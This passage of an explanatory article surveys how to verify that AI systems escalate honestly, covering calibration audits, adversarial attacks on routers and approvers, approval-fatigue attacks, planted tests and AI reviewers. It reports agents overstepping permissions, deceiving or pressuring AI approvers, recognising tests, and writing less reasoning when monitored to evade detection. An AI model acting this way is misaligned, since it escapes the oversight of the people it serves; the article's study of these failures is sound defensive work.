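If x is 60, K is 11 and Δ is 7, the tag is 431. To pretend that x was 95, the lender would need the tag 676, which it can't calculate without knowing Δ. It could guess Δ in this small example, but the real protocol uses numbers so large that a correct guess is extremely unlikely. The sum of two tags is also a valid tag for the sum of the two hidden numbers, so the parties can total a bin's confidence scores without revealing any of them. The ECE suits this kind of proof because it consists mostly of sums.

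The protocol guarantees that a cheating lender can't fake the result and that a prying auditor learns nothing else about the model, but not that the lender trained the model honestly. Methods for proving how a model was trained are practical only for simple models. Proving that the model ran correctly isn't enough, because a tampered model that reports 60% does compute 60%. The calibration test exposes the tampering, and the proof ensures that the test used the committed model.

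The lender could still pass the audit with one model and use another on real applicants. To rule this out, the lender would have to prove that each real decision also came from the committed model.

### How well detection worked

Rabanser and colleagues tampered with models for five datasets. In each case, they lowered the model's confidence for one group only.

| Task and targeted group | Group's share of data | Accuracy in group, before and after | ECE, before and after | Gap in targeted bin |
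|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, one region | 5.3% | 100% / 100% | 0.033 / 0.091 | 0.37 |
| Classifying pictures, willow trees | 1.0% | 92.0% / 92.2% | 0.066 / 0.182 | 0.58 |
| Estimating age from faces, white men | 22.9% | 61.7% / 61.8% | 0.067 / 0.173 | 0.33 |
| Loan repayment, people under 35 with low credit scores seeking home improvement loans | 2.2% | 93.6% / 93.7% | 0.009 / 0.029 | 0.11 |
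| Income above $50,000, married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 76.3% / 76.3% | 0.011 / 0.023 | 0.09 |

Accuracy hardly changed anywhere, while the ECE at least doubled in every row. But an auditor usually sees only the second ECE figure and must compare it with a fixed tolerance. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a realistic tolerance might be between 0.01 and 0.03. At a limit of 0.03, three of the five honest models would fail, and the tampered models for loans and incomes would pass. The gaps in the targeted bins are well above that limit, which is a good reason for the protocol to check each bin. The auditor therefore also needs to know first how large the gaps tend to be in an honest model for the same task.

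The willow result probably makes the ECE look more sensitive than it is. Willows are 1% of the pictures, so changing the model's confidence on them can't move the ECE by more than 0.02, yet it rose by 0.116. Most of the rise must come from other pictures, presumably because the retraining disturbed the model's calibration overall. A more careful operator might avoid that side effect, so the gap in the targeted bin is better evidence.

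Milder tampering is harder to detect but less useful to the operator. In the mildest version tested on faces, the gap in the targeted bin fell from 0.33 to 0.09. But the targeted group's confidence scores overlapped 91% with everyone else's, so no threshold could have singled out the group.

In a cruder version, the operator lowered confidence as far as possible without trying to preserve the right answers. Accuracy on willows fell from 92% to 6%, while the ECE rose only from 0.066 to 0.070. The calibration test would have missed this, and an ordinary accuracy test might have too, because accuracy over all pictures fell by only 1.6 points. An accuracy test on willows alone would have caught it. An auditor therefore needs to run both tests on each group separately.

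The proof took 0.42 seconds per application for the loan model on a laptop, so the 9,000 applications in the reference data would take about an hour. For the face model, Rabanser and colleagues estimate 333 seconds per picture. At that rate, its 4,741 pictures would take about 18 days, and the two sides would have to exchange about 6 terabytes of data. Rabanser and colleagues suggest spreading the work over several machines or using fewer reference cases.

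### What the audit can't see

The test can find a gap only if the reference data include people from the affected group. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the group from the data, detection became steadily less reliable. With nobody from the group left, the models still looked slightly underconfident, but not enough for an auditor to rely on. The remaining underconfidence probably arose because the tampering also lowered confidence for similar cases just outside the group.

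Understated confidence is harder to detect in a small group when there are fewer reference cases. Suppose the data include five members of the group, and the model reports 60% confidence on each but is right on all five. A model with accurate confidence scores would get all five right about 8% of the time (0.6 to the fifth power), so the result is weak evidence of understatement. With 20 members, the chance of at least 19 correct answers is about 0.05%. In the loan dataset, where the targeted group is 2.2% of applicants, an auditor would need to draw about 900 applications at random to get 20 from the group. An auditor who already suspects a group can collect more cases from it directly.

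The lender could supply the reference data itself, and the protocol can keep that data hidden from the auditor. This costs less, but the auditor then has to trust the lender to choose representative cases. Rabanser and colleagues recommend this option only where deliberate cheating is less of a concern, such as quality checks in medicine or government.

A perfectly calibrated model can also escalate badly. Rabanser points out in the thesis that calibration alone can't fix errors in how a model ranks cases by certainty. A loan model that reports 90% confidence on every application and is right on 90% of them has an ECE of zero. But if it refers only applications below 80% confidence, it would never refer any. A lender that wanted to keep cases away from its loan officers could pass the audit with this model.

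### Misleading the system that assigns cases

Outsiders usually can't retrain a model, but they can often influence the data it receives. Rabanser and colleagues cite 2023 work by Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz showing that corrupted training data or altered inputs can make a cautious classifier hand over far more cases than it should, overburdening the people who review them.

The most detailed work on outside attacks concerns learning to defer, a family of methods for training a system to decide who should handle each case. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) studies a version in which developers first train a main model and choose a set of experts, who may be people or other models. The developers then train a router, which scores the main model and each expert for every new case and assigns the case to the highest scorer. A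 hospital could use such a router to let software read routine scans and send unusual ones to a specialist.

An attacker can change these scores by altering a case too slightly for a person to notice. An untargeted attack aims only to steer the case away from the best choice, while a targeted attack aims to send it to a particular expert, such as the weakest one or a business partner of the attacker who earns a fee for each case. Either attack can suppress an escalation by keeping a hard scan with the software, or cause a false one by sending an easy scan to a specialist.

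Montreuil and colleagues tested a standard router on pictures from 100 categories, with three simulated experts. The third expert was competent in only a few categories, and the attacker knew this. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system with a standard router and with one trained with their defence, SARD.

| Condition | Standard router | Router trained with SARD |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8% | 67.0% |
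| Untargeted attack | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Attack steering cases to expert 1 | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| Attack steering cases to expert 2 | 45.4% | 62.1% |
| Attack steering cases to the weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

Accuracy collapsed only because the attacks sent each case to the wrong model or expert. The main model and the experts themselves were as good as before.

### How the defence works

SARD trains the router to keep its scores steady when a case changes slightly. Suppose the router gives the main model 2.0, specialist A 1.5 and specialist B 0.5. The main model leads by 0.5 and 1.5. A small alteration changes the scores to 1.6, 1.7 and 0.5, so the leads become −0.1 and 1.1, and the case goes to specialist A. The leads have changed by 0.6 and 0.4, a combined distance of 0.72 (the square root of 0.36 + 0.16). During training, SARD looks for the alteration that produces the largest such distance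 within a set limit and adds a penalty in proportion to it:

```
loss for one candidate = weight × (ordinary routing loss + ν × largest change in its leads)
```

The number ν sets how much steadiness counts compared with ordinary performance. Each candidate's weight is the sum of the error penalties and fees from giving the case to each of the other candidates. If the main model would get a case wrong, for a penalty of 1, and the only specialist would get it right for a fee of 0.1, the specialist's weight is 1 and the main model's is 0.1. The router therefore learns mainly to send such cases to the specialist, and to keep doing so when someone tampers with them.

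The theoretical guarantee links the training loss to the result that matters, which is the system's cost under the worst alteration allowed. If the main model's cost is within ε₀ of the best possible and the router's training loss is within ε₁ of its own best, then in the logarithmic version of the method

```
worst-case cost ≤ best possible worst-case cost + ε₀ + 0.69 × ε₁
```

With ε₀ at 0.02 and ε₁ at 0.05, the system is within about 0.055 of the best possible, though the best possible system could still be poor. The bound assumes that the router is flexible enough to represent the best assignment and that the attack does not affect the answers of the main model and the experts. It covers only alterations up to a fixed size. The bound applies to a loss that is awkward to minimise. SARD instead minimises a smoother loss that is never lower, so a gap from the best possible may remain however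 long the training lasts.

The defence, SARD, worked well on two other tasks, and reduced performance without an attack by less than on the first. In predicting house prices, an attack that steered cases to the weakest expert raised the standard system's error from 0.17 to 0.41, while the error with SARD rose from 0.17 to 0.18. In finding objects in photographs, the untargeted attack cut the standard system's precision score from 44.4 to 9.7. With SARD, the score fell from 43.9 to 39.0.

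Whether to use SARD depends on how often attacks happen. On the 100-category pictures, it lowers accuracy by 5.8 points when nobody attacks and raises it by 32.6 points on cases under untargeted attack. It therefore improves average accuracy only if more than about 15% of cases are under attack, which would be a lot for most services. For the object-finding task, the threshold is below 2%. But an attacker would probably pick the cases where a mistake is most valuable, so average accuracy understates the defence's value.

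In these systems, developers train the main model and the router separately. *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that learn to answer and to refer together. In such systems, a single altered input can make the model's answer wrong and block the referral that would have corrected it. An attacker can also force an unnecessary referral. The paper's defence, which extends the same idea to the model's answers, substantially improved results against untargeted and targeted attacks on images and tables of data.

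### Burying one request among many

An outsider can keep a reviewer too busy to notice an important case, without having to mislead the router. MITRE's *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers attackers who set off large numbers of minor alerts or agent actions that need human approval. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps* reports that Google DeepMind researchers list approval fatigue among the traps aimed at the person behind an agent, and consider attacks of that kind largely unexplored.

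*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates such an attack on someone approving a coding agent's actions. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. The attacker hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. If the system asks for approval of 88% of harmless actions, the malicious one gets through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. If it asks for approval of only 26%, the attack always fails with fewer than about 100 harmless actions and needs about 250 to reach its maximum success rate of 80%.

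All of these numbers come from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges, so they illustrate a mechanism rather than predict what real reviewers would do. The comparison also appears to assume that the malicious action always reaches the reviewer, but a system that asks less often will let some dangerous actions through without asking. In a related simulation with the same reviewer, the best setting still let 42% of dangerous actions through, compared with 57% when the system asked about everything.

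Asking less often therefore makes the attack harder but doesn't fully prevent it. An operator could also limit how many requests one source can trigger, group similar requests into a single question, and put irreversible actions in a separate queue that routine requests can't fill. The studies didn't test these measures, but each makes it harder for an outsider to use up the attention that a serious request needs.

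### From classifiers to language-model agents

Apart from Turan's simulation, these results come from classifiers and other models that make one prediction per case. Montreuil and colleagues used simulated experts or other models as experts, so their tests involved no human workload or judgement. Language-model agents have similar weaknesses, but the evidence is more scattered.

The closest parallel is software that sends easy queries to a cheap, weaker language model and hard ones to an expensive, stronger one. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) found that text added to a query could reliably move it from the cheap model to the expensive one, while on average only 1.2% of queries moved the other way. This is a form of false escalation, and the operator pays for it. *RerouteGuard* (2026) describes attackers who may instead want to keep a hard query on the weaker model, which lowers the quality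 of the answer, or to send a harmful request to a model with weaker safeguards. Both resemble suppressed escalation, except that the stronger model takes the place of the human reviewer.

Outsiders can also distort the confidence that a language model states in words or numbers, according to *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025). Like any other bias in an agent's confidence, this distortion would affect when the agent asks questions.

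Outsiders can also make models refuse legitimate work. In *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025), slight changes to an image made four models refuse at least 88% of 161 requests that they normally answered. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related attack that makes safety filters reject harmless requests. If the operator sends refused requests to staff, these refusals add to their workload just as escalations would.

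*ForesightSafety-SAGE* describes a simulated episode in which an attacker suppressed an agent's escalation by telling it that time was running out and that a pending approval was good enough. The agent made the final decision to release a piece of software and, under further pressure, started the rollout, although the release manager had confirmed neither step. Accepting that the question had already been answered was enough to keep the agent from escalating, even if it judged its own confidence correctly.

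The defences carry over less well than the attacks. SARD's guarantee covers only alterations that are small by a numerical measure, such as slight changes to the colours in a picture. It doesn't cover a sentence planted in a document, which isn't small in that sense. *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) reports tests on question answering with language models, but lists word-by-word routing inside the models as ongoing work.

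The calibration audit needs many comparable cases with known right answers and a confidence score for each, and few of an agent's decisions to ask have either a known right answer or a score. An operator could also make a language model hesitate without retraining it, by adding a line to its standing instructions that tells it to ask certain customers for more documents. A proof about the model alone wouldn't cover that line, so the operator would have to commit to the instructions and the referral threshold as well. Computing time is another obstacle to the proofs, since language models are vastly larger than the face model that would have needed 18 days.

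A simpler test might work better for agents. An auditor could submit pairs of requests that differ only in the customer's group and compare how often the agent asks each group for more information. This requires no confidence scores or access to the model. However, it would find only differences the auditor thought to look for, and an operator that recognised the test requests could handle them differently.

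An operator can guard against outsiders by letting text from an untrusted source give the agent a reason to ask, but never take one away. This rule doesn't depend on the model's confidence. If the storage agent finds a note among the stored files claiming that the auditors no longer need the old backups, it still has to ask the finance manager, and it should mention where the note came from. The rule blocks the simplest way to suppress a question, but it also lets an outsider create as many questions as they like, so it works only if the operator also limits how many requests one source can cause.

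## Who can verify that a system escalates honestly

An operator can tell an agent when it must ask, but a finance manager who answers its questions can't confirm from them that the agent obeys. If the agent dishonestly fails to escalate a case, no person sees that case.

*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) gives an example of how escalations could mislead a reviewer without any dishonesty. An AI agent investigated 60 possible frauds, and a rule sent two of them to human review. The agent's own verdict was wrong in both, so both referrals looked justified. But the system also got 19 of the 58 cases it settled alone wrong. A reviewer who saw only the two referrals would have concluded that the system reliably picked out the cases that needed review. The sample is small, however, and the researchers wrote the referral rule after inspecting the same 60 cases.

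A system escalates honestly if it asks whenever its stated rule requires it to, and if its questions don't lean towards an answer that suits the system. Detecting missed escalations requires a different test from detecting slanted questions.

### Sampling the silent cases

The most direct check is to draw silent cases at random and have someone judge whether each should have gone to a person. If a share p of them should have, and the auditor reads n, the chance of finding at least one is

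```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If 1% of cases contain a fault, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one of them. The chance falls quickly for rarer faults.

| Silent cases that should have been escalated | Chance that 300 reviews find at least one | Reviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 29,956 |

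At ten minutes per case, the audit in the last row would take about 5,000 hours. The figures also assume that the auditor recognises every fault. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the 95% in the first row falls to 78%.

An audit that finds no faults can still leave many undetected. After 300 clean reviews, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the fault rate is below about 1% (roughly 3 divided by the number of reviews). An agent that makes a million decisions a year without escalating them could still get nearly 10,000 wrong.

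Serious faults may well be rarer than that. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff for the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), with the new model taking the final turn and another model simulating the results of its commands. An AI monitor flagged 34 of these runs (0.063%) for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Several of the published examples are silent cases. In one, a user asked for an hourly helper to fix failing code checks. Without asking, the model gave the helper every available permission and switched off approval for individual actions. A random sample of 300 runs would have had a 17% chance of including any of the 34. OpenAI found them because the monitor read every run, so the count depends on the monitor's accuracy.

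Auditors can find more faults by sampling more heavily where faults are more likely. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 decisions without escalating them, and 500 of these are deletions. Suppose also that 100 of the 10,000 should have been escalated, including 80 deletions. A random sample of 300 decisions would contain about three of these faults, while a sample of 200 deletions and 100 other decisions would contain about 32. The auditor can then estimate the overall fault rate by weighting each group's rate by its share of all 10,000 decisions.

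If the auditor doesn't know where the faults are, a small pilot can help. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a pilot audit of 350 records that an AI model had labelled. The audit found 62 cases the model had missed and eight it had flagged wrongly. The misses accounted for an estimated 91% of the resulting bias, so it made sense to check more of the unflagged records next. With a better labelling rule, the estimate was 51%, with an interval from 13% to 84%, so it made sense to keep checking both groups.

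Choosing cases by risk also helps when auditors are short of time. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) simulated an AI auditor that reviewed decisions about who should receive scarce resources. When the auditor could do only one review per turn, the share of cases it reviewed fell from 100% to 65.6%, but it judged those cases about as well as before. It recovered most of the lost coverage when it first reviewed denials, along with any decision whose stated reasons mentioned a protected attribute. But an agent that writes its own reasons could learn to write ones that keep its decisions at the back of the queue, so every audit should also include some cases picked at random.

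When a system follows readable rules, an auditor can review the rules instead of the cases. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies this to software that helps allocate donated kidneys. Clinicians would check 113 rules rather than 21,574 organs. In a trial, a language model standing in for the clinicians recommended keeping 62 rules, sending cases covered by 43 others to physicians, and reconsidering eight. A language-model agent has no such list of rules for most of its decisions, but the software around it often has one, such as a list of commands that never need approval.

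By sampling an agent's work, an auditor can establish how often the agent stayed silent when it should have asked, but not why. To do this, the auditor needs to decide in advance when the agent should ask and to have a record that the agent didn't write. Because sampling happens afterward, it can't prevent harm such as the loss of backups.

### Planting cases with a known answer

An auditor who plants a test case knows the right response and doesn't have to wait for a rare fault to occur. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used this method to test Anthropic's automatic approver, the check that replaces most permission requests in its coding agent. They wrote 128 ambiguous requests and decided beforehand which targets each one covered. In one, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" in a queue that also contains other people's jobs with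 similar names.

The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. The approver let through 115 of those, a miss rate of 81%, while Anthropic had measured 17% on 52 real cases. Ji, Li and colleagues stress that the two rates aren't comparable, because their test deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Anthropic has also changed the approver since. But the gap means that an operator can learn little from a published miss rate unless their own cases resemble the ones in the test.

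Of the 115 misses in the test, 51 were edits to files inside the project folder. The approver never examines such edits, so better judgement would not have caught them. When the usual command for deleting stored objects was missing, for example, the agent edited the file that listed them. Anthropic had published this exemption, so an auditor could have questioned it by reading the rules, without running any tests.

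Planted cases are less useful once the developer has seen them, because the developer can fix how the system handles those cases without fixing how it handles similar ones. Anthropic therefore had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack the approver with two sets of cases and keep one set secret. Anthropic then strengthened the approver against the first set. Afterwards, the approver caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

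Auditors also need to check what a system does after it asks a question. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated security exercises that prohibited attacks on outside systems. The model often asked the user for permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead (27%) after receiving only automated messages, including some it had identified as automated in its reasoning. A test that only counted questions would have scored those cases in the model's favor.

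### When the system recognises the test

A system that can tell planted cases from real ones could ask questions only when the case is planted. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell the difference. It gave each model 746 records of AI conversations and agent runs, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions about each one, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of the three developers of closed models scored higher than its predecessors.

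Suppose the storage agent recognises half of an audit's planted cases and always asks in those, but asks in only 60% of the cases it believes are real. The audit would show it asking 80% of the time, while the finance manager would be asked in 60% of real cases.

Li and colleagues measured an ability, but the evidence on whether models use it is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also cites Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, so this can happen. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. Partly for that reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not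 substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

An auditor can't solve this by discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that a model may notice a test without mentioning it. Making tests resemble real work is more promising. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) argues that if the mix of tasks is the same in testing and in use, any suspicion the tasks themselves arouse will be equal in both, so the test will remain representative.

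OpenAI's replays of real tasks follow this approach, but they don't remove the problem. The new model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of replays, compared with 0.76% of the original traffic, although different models had produced that traffic. When a judge model compared each replay with the original, it picked the replay as the real one 42.6% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

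An operator can plant test cases in live work, which a developer can't do before release. For example, a company could put a folder of disposable copies in its storage account, alongside a realistic retention rule, and see whether the agent asks before clearing the folder. Because everything else the agent sees would be real, it would have far fewer signs that it was being tested.

### Asking the same thing in different words

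To test whether the questions that do arrive are slanted, which neither sampling nor planting reveals, an operator can have someone write a second question about the same decision from the same facts, without seeing the agent's version. The operator can then show each version to a random half of the people who face that decision.

Suppose 100 people see each version, and 62% choose deletion with the agent's question but only 44% with the other. The difference is 18 percentage points, and its standard error is

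```
√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.44 × 0.56 / 100) = 0.069
```

or about 7 points. The 95% interval runs from about 4 to 32 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect remains uncertain. With 25 people per version, the standard error would be 14 points and the same difference would prove little.

If the two versions get different answers, the form of the question matters. That doesn't show which version is closer to what people want, because the independent writer may have a slant too. To find out, the operator could ask a third group an open question, or compare how often people later reverse their decisions, as when testing a "(Recommended)" label. Finding no difference isn't conclusive either, because both versions might leave out the archive move, or the agent's wording might push some people towards deletion and others away from it.

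One slanted question could be an accident, so a pattern across many questions is stronger evidence. Suppose an operator tests 40 pairs and finds that in 30 of them the agent's version moved answers towards whichever option finishes the job sooner. If shifts in either direction were equally likely, 30 or more would favour the quicker option in only about one in 900 such tests. The operator would have good reason to suspect the agent's training or instructions, even if few of the 40 differences were statistically significant on their own.

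Like Schuman's split sample, the method needs many people facing similar decisions, such as the customers of a shop or a bank. For a single important decision, a company could give the second version to a colleague and have the two people compare answers before the agent acts.

### Asking the system itself

The easiest check is to ask the agent after each job whether it left anything out. An agent that hid something might hide it again, so researchers have tried to train models to confess.

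*Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained a model on 770 examples of admitting factual mistakes in earlier answers. The researchers then gave the model a hidden harmful objective in its instructions, let it work, and questioned it. The model admitted the objective almost every time, even when its instructions told it not to, while the other methods they compared, including an AI monitor, detected almost nothing. This is encouraging because nobody had trained the model to admit to hidden goals. But the goals came from written instructions, and habits picked up in training may be harder for a model to report.

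Rewarding a model for confessing can fail if the model is penalized for what it confesses. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes OpenAI work in which a model writes a separate confession after its main answer and is rewarded for the confession's honesty, regardless of how well it did the task. The paper's own method trains a small set of extra weights to report honestly on the model's work. Developers switch these weights on only after the model has finished, so training them can't change how the model does the task.

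Auditors will also probably learn more by asking a system about specific events than about its general habits. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models describe their own tendencies consistently, but that the descriptions fit other models about as well as the models that gave them. "Do you usually ask before deleting?" will therefore probably produce a generic answer. If an auditor asks "Did you read a retention rule before you deleted this folder?", they can compare the answer with the log.

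Models also differ greatly in how often they admit making false claims. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents that had made false claims to get a request approved then had to say whether they had stated anything they believed to be false. Claude Sonnet 4.6 admitted it 18% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 100%. At those rates, if two agents each deceived someone in 50 of 100 jobs, one would confess to nine and the other to 50, and an operator who compared confessions would replace the more candid one. An admission is good evidence that the agent made a false claim, but a denial is hard to interpret until someone has measured how often that model admits them.

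### Asking another AI

AI reviewers can read every case in which a system did not escalate, and they don't tire. Anthropic's approver also caught far more of the planted dangerous commands than the paid testers did. But an agent might persuade its reviewer to accept its view.

Smith and colleagues tested this by having one AI agent ask another to approve a piece of code, a research report or a plan for handling personal data. The approver checked each request against a written policy, and every request had a flaw that justified rejection. The researchers told the requesting agent to win approval through persuasion, deception or threats, and compared the results with runs in which it simply submitted the request.

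| Instruction to the requesting agent | Rise in approvals, all runs | Rise in approvals, runs where the agent complied |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 19 points | 18 points |
| Deceive | 31 points | 36 points |
| Threaten | 6 points | 15 points |

Some of each increase comes from persistence, because agents given these instructions could keep arguing after a rejection, while agents in the comparison runs couldn't. Agents told to persuade were also told not to make false claims, but 57% of their conversations contained one. Because the agents were following instructions, the experiment measures what they can do, not how often they would do it unprompted. The three approvers were also smaller or older than the best available models.

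The approvers handled open pressure much better than false information. When they rejected a request after a threat, they mentioned the threat 80% of the time and usually added that it did not affect their decision. But in code review they accepted statements that nobody in the conversation could check, such as which traffic reached a server, and repeated them as facts. An approver that has only the agent's account of the storage job could be misled in the same way by a claim like "nobody has opened these backups in years".

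One remedy is to withhold the agent's account from the approver. Anthropic found that its approver did worse on cases of overreach when it could also read the agent's messages and the results of its commands. But without those results, an approver can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

Reading an agent's private reasoning can also help people see past its persuasive framing, but this method may be getting less reliable. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than its predecessor's. Learning that a monitor was reading its reasoning sometimes led the model to write less, which occasionally let it escape detection. However, the new model was easier than the old one to monitor from its actions alone.

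### Who checks the checker

Anyone who relies on an AI reviewer needs to know how often it is wrong, but published checks of reviewers are often tiny. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) used three AI judges to detect agents that exceeded their authority, and had a person check ten verdicts from each. Two of the judges agreed with the person on every case the person could decide. But a judge that is right in all ten cases of a random sample could still be wrong up to 26% of the time. The study presents the check as a way to catch badly faulty judges, not to measure their error rate precisely.

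It helps to have a second AI from another developer check the first, because it is less likely to share the first one's blind spots. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated system that reviews research on how people work with AI, has a Claude model recheck random samples of 30 decisions by its GPT models. Claude agreed with them on 90% of the sampled decisions at one stage and 83% at another. Some disagreements arose only because Claude couldn't open the full paper. Agreement doesn't prove that a decision was right, because both models can make the same mistake.

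The regress can end, because each layer of review can leave fewer cases for the next to check. Suppose a system stayed silent in 10,000 cases and should have escalated 100 of them. An AI reviewer flags 80 of those 100, along with 2% of the harmless cases, so people have to read 278 cases instead of 10,000. But the 20 cases the reviewer missed are spread over 9,722 unflagged ones, and a random sample of 300 has only a 46% chance of including at least one of them.

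Planting known faults is a faster way to measure the reviewer than checking a random sample. If the operator mixes 100 known faults into the reviewer's work and it catches 80, its catch rate is probably between 71% and 87% for faults of that kind. The chain of checking ends with the people who wrote the faults and know the answers, so nobody has to trust another judge's opinion. This test doesn't measure how well the reviewer catches kinds of fault that no one thought to plant, so the random sample is still necessary for those.

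### Who could be responsible

Users are badly placed to verify that a system escalates honestly. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) argues that even when each person delegates to AI sensibly, the collective result can be too little checking, and that institutions have to set the standards. Suppose an audit costs $5,000 and would be worth $20 to each of an agent's 1,000 customers. It would be worth $20,000 in total, but any customer who paid for it alone would lose $4,980.

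| Who checks | Main advantage | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can test before release and change the training | Benefits from good results |
| Operator | Holds the silent cases and knows what a mistake costs | May profit from silence or slanted questions |
| Outside auditor | Can keep test cases secret from the developer | Often has little time and limited access |
| Regulator | Can demand records and impose penalties | Depends on records that others keep |

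Operators are the natural choice for routine sampling because they have the logs, but they also have a financial reason to limit human oversight. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a letter in The Business Times from an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. The letter recommends collecting evidence on where human checks catch serious problems and where they only add delay. This evidence would be useful, but an operator that looks only at its existing checks would learn nothing about the cases that never reached a check.

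Outside auditors don't share the operator's interest, but they work under tight limits. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra and could see the model's reasoning on two of them. AISI examined the same model and warns that it tested only a narrow range of undesired behaviour. Both depended on the developer for access. A cryptographic check would let an auditor test whether a lender's secret model is calibrated, but not whether a language-model agent asks the right questions.

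*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) proposes a way for regulators to decide when to look more closely at a decision system. It treats the companies that build and use these systems as the public's agents, which may use secrecy to serve themselves. A strongly lopsided pattern of errors would create a presumption in favour of disclosure, which the company could rebut with a good explanation. If an insurer's AI wrongly settled 200 claims without asking anyone, and 170 of the errors favoured the insurer, the insurer would have to explain why. Error rates reveal little about how a system works, so Cofone and Strandburg think companies can publish them without exposing trade secrets or helping people cheat. But a company can publish an error rate for the cases its system didn't escalate only if someone has sampled those cases.

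### What developers' own rules require

An auditor needs a standard to judge whether a system should have asked or escalated when it stayed silent, and developers' published rules provide part of one. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy that lists when they must stop for the user's approval, for example before making purchases or sending certain messages. The company tested the policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files.

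| Share of runs with an unwanted outcome | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, any kind | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The written rule made a large difference to the older model and a small one to the newer model, which OpenAI had already trained to be more careful. OpenAI ran these tests itself and didn't report how many unnecessary questions the rule caused.

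Anthropic's rules for its automatic approver list more than 20 kinds of action to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage. A blocked agent should look for a safer route, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software hands over to a person. If nobody is available, the software ends the session. These rules are specific enough for an auditor to test directly.

The companies' rules on manipulation are broader. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave, says that an assistant must not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and it counts concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as steering. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, treats influence that the model wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign, much like the hypothetical disclosure test. It also advises Claude to keep working where it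 can while it waits for a person, and says that a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. An agent that left out the archive move to save itself work would violate both companies' rules. Neither document says how an outsider could check, so proving a violation would take the kind of tests described above.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only when the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A list of options that costs a company $400 a month almost certainly wouldn't count as causing significant harm, but one that led people into ruinous loans might.

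The Act's duties on human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of the risk of over-relying on them, override their decisions and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Software that assesses a person's creditworthiness is generally high-risk, but an agent that tidies a company's storage account normally isn't.

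The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Once the duties apply, companies will also have to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months, which would give an auditor silent cases to sample. The Act doesn't set how many of these cases anyone must read.
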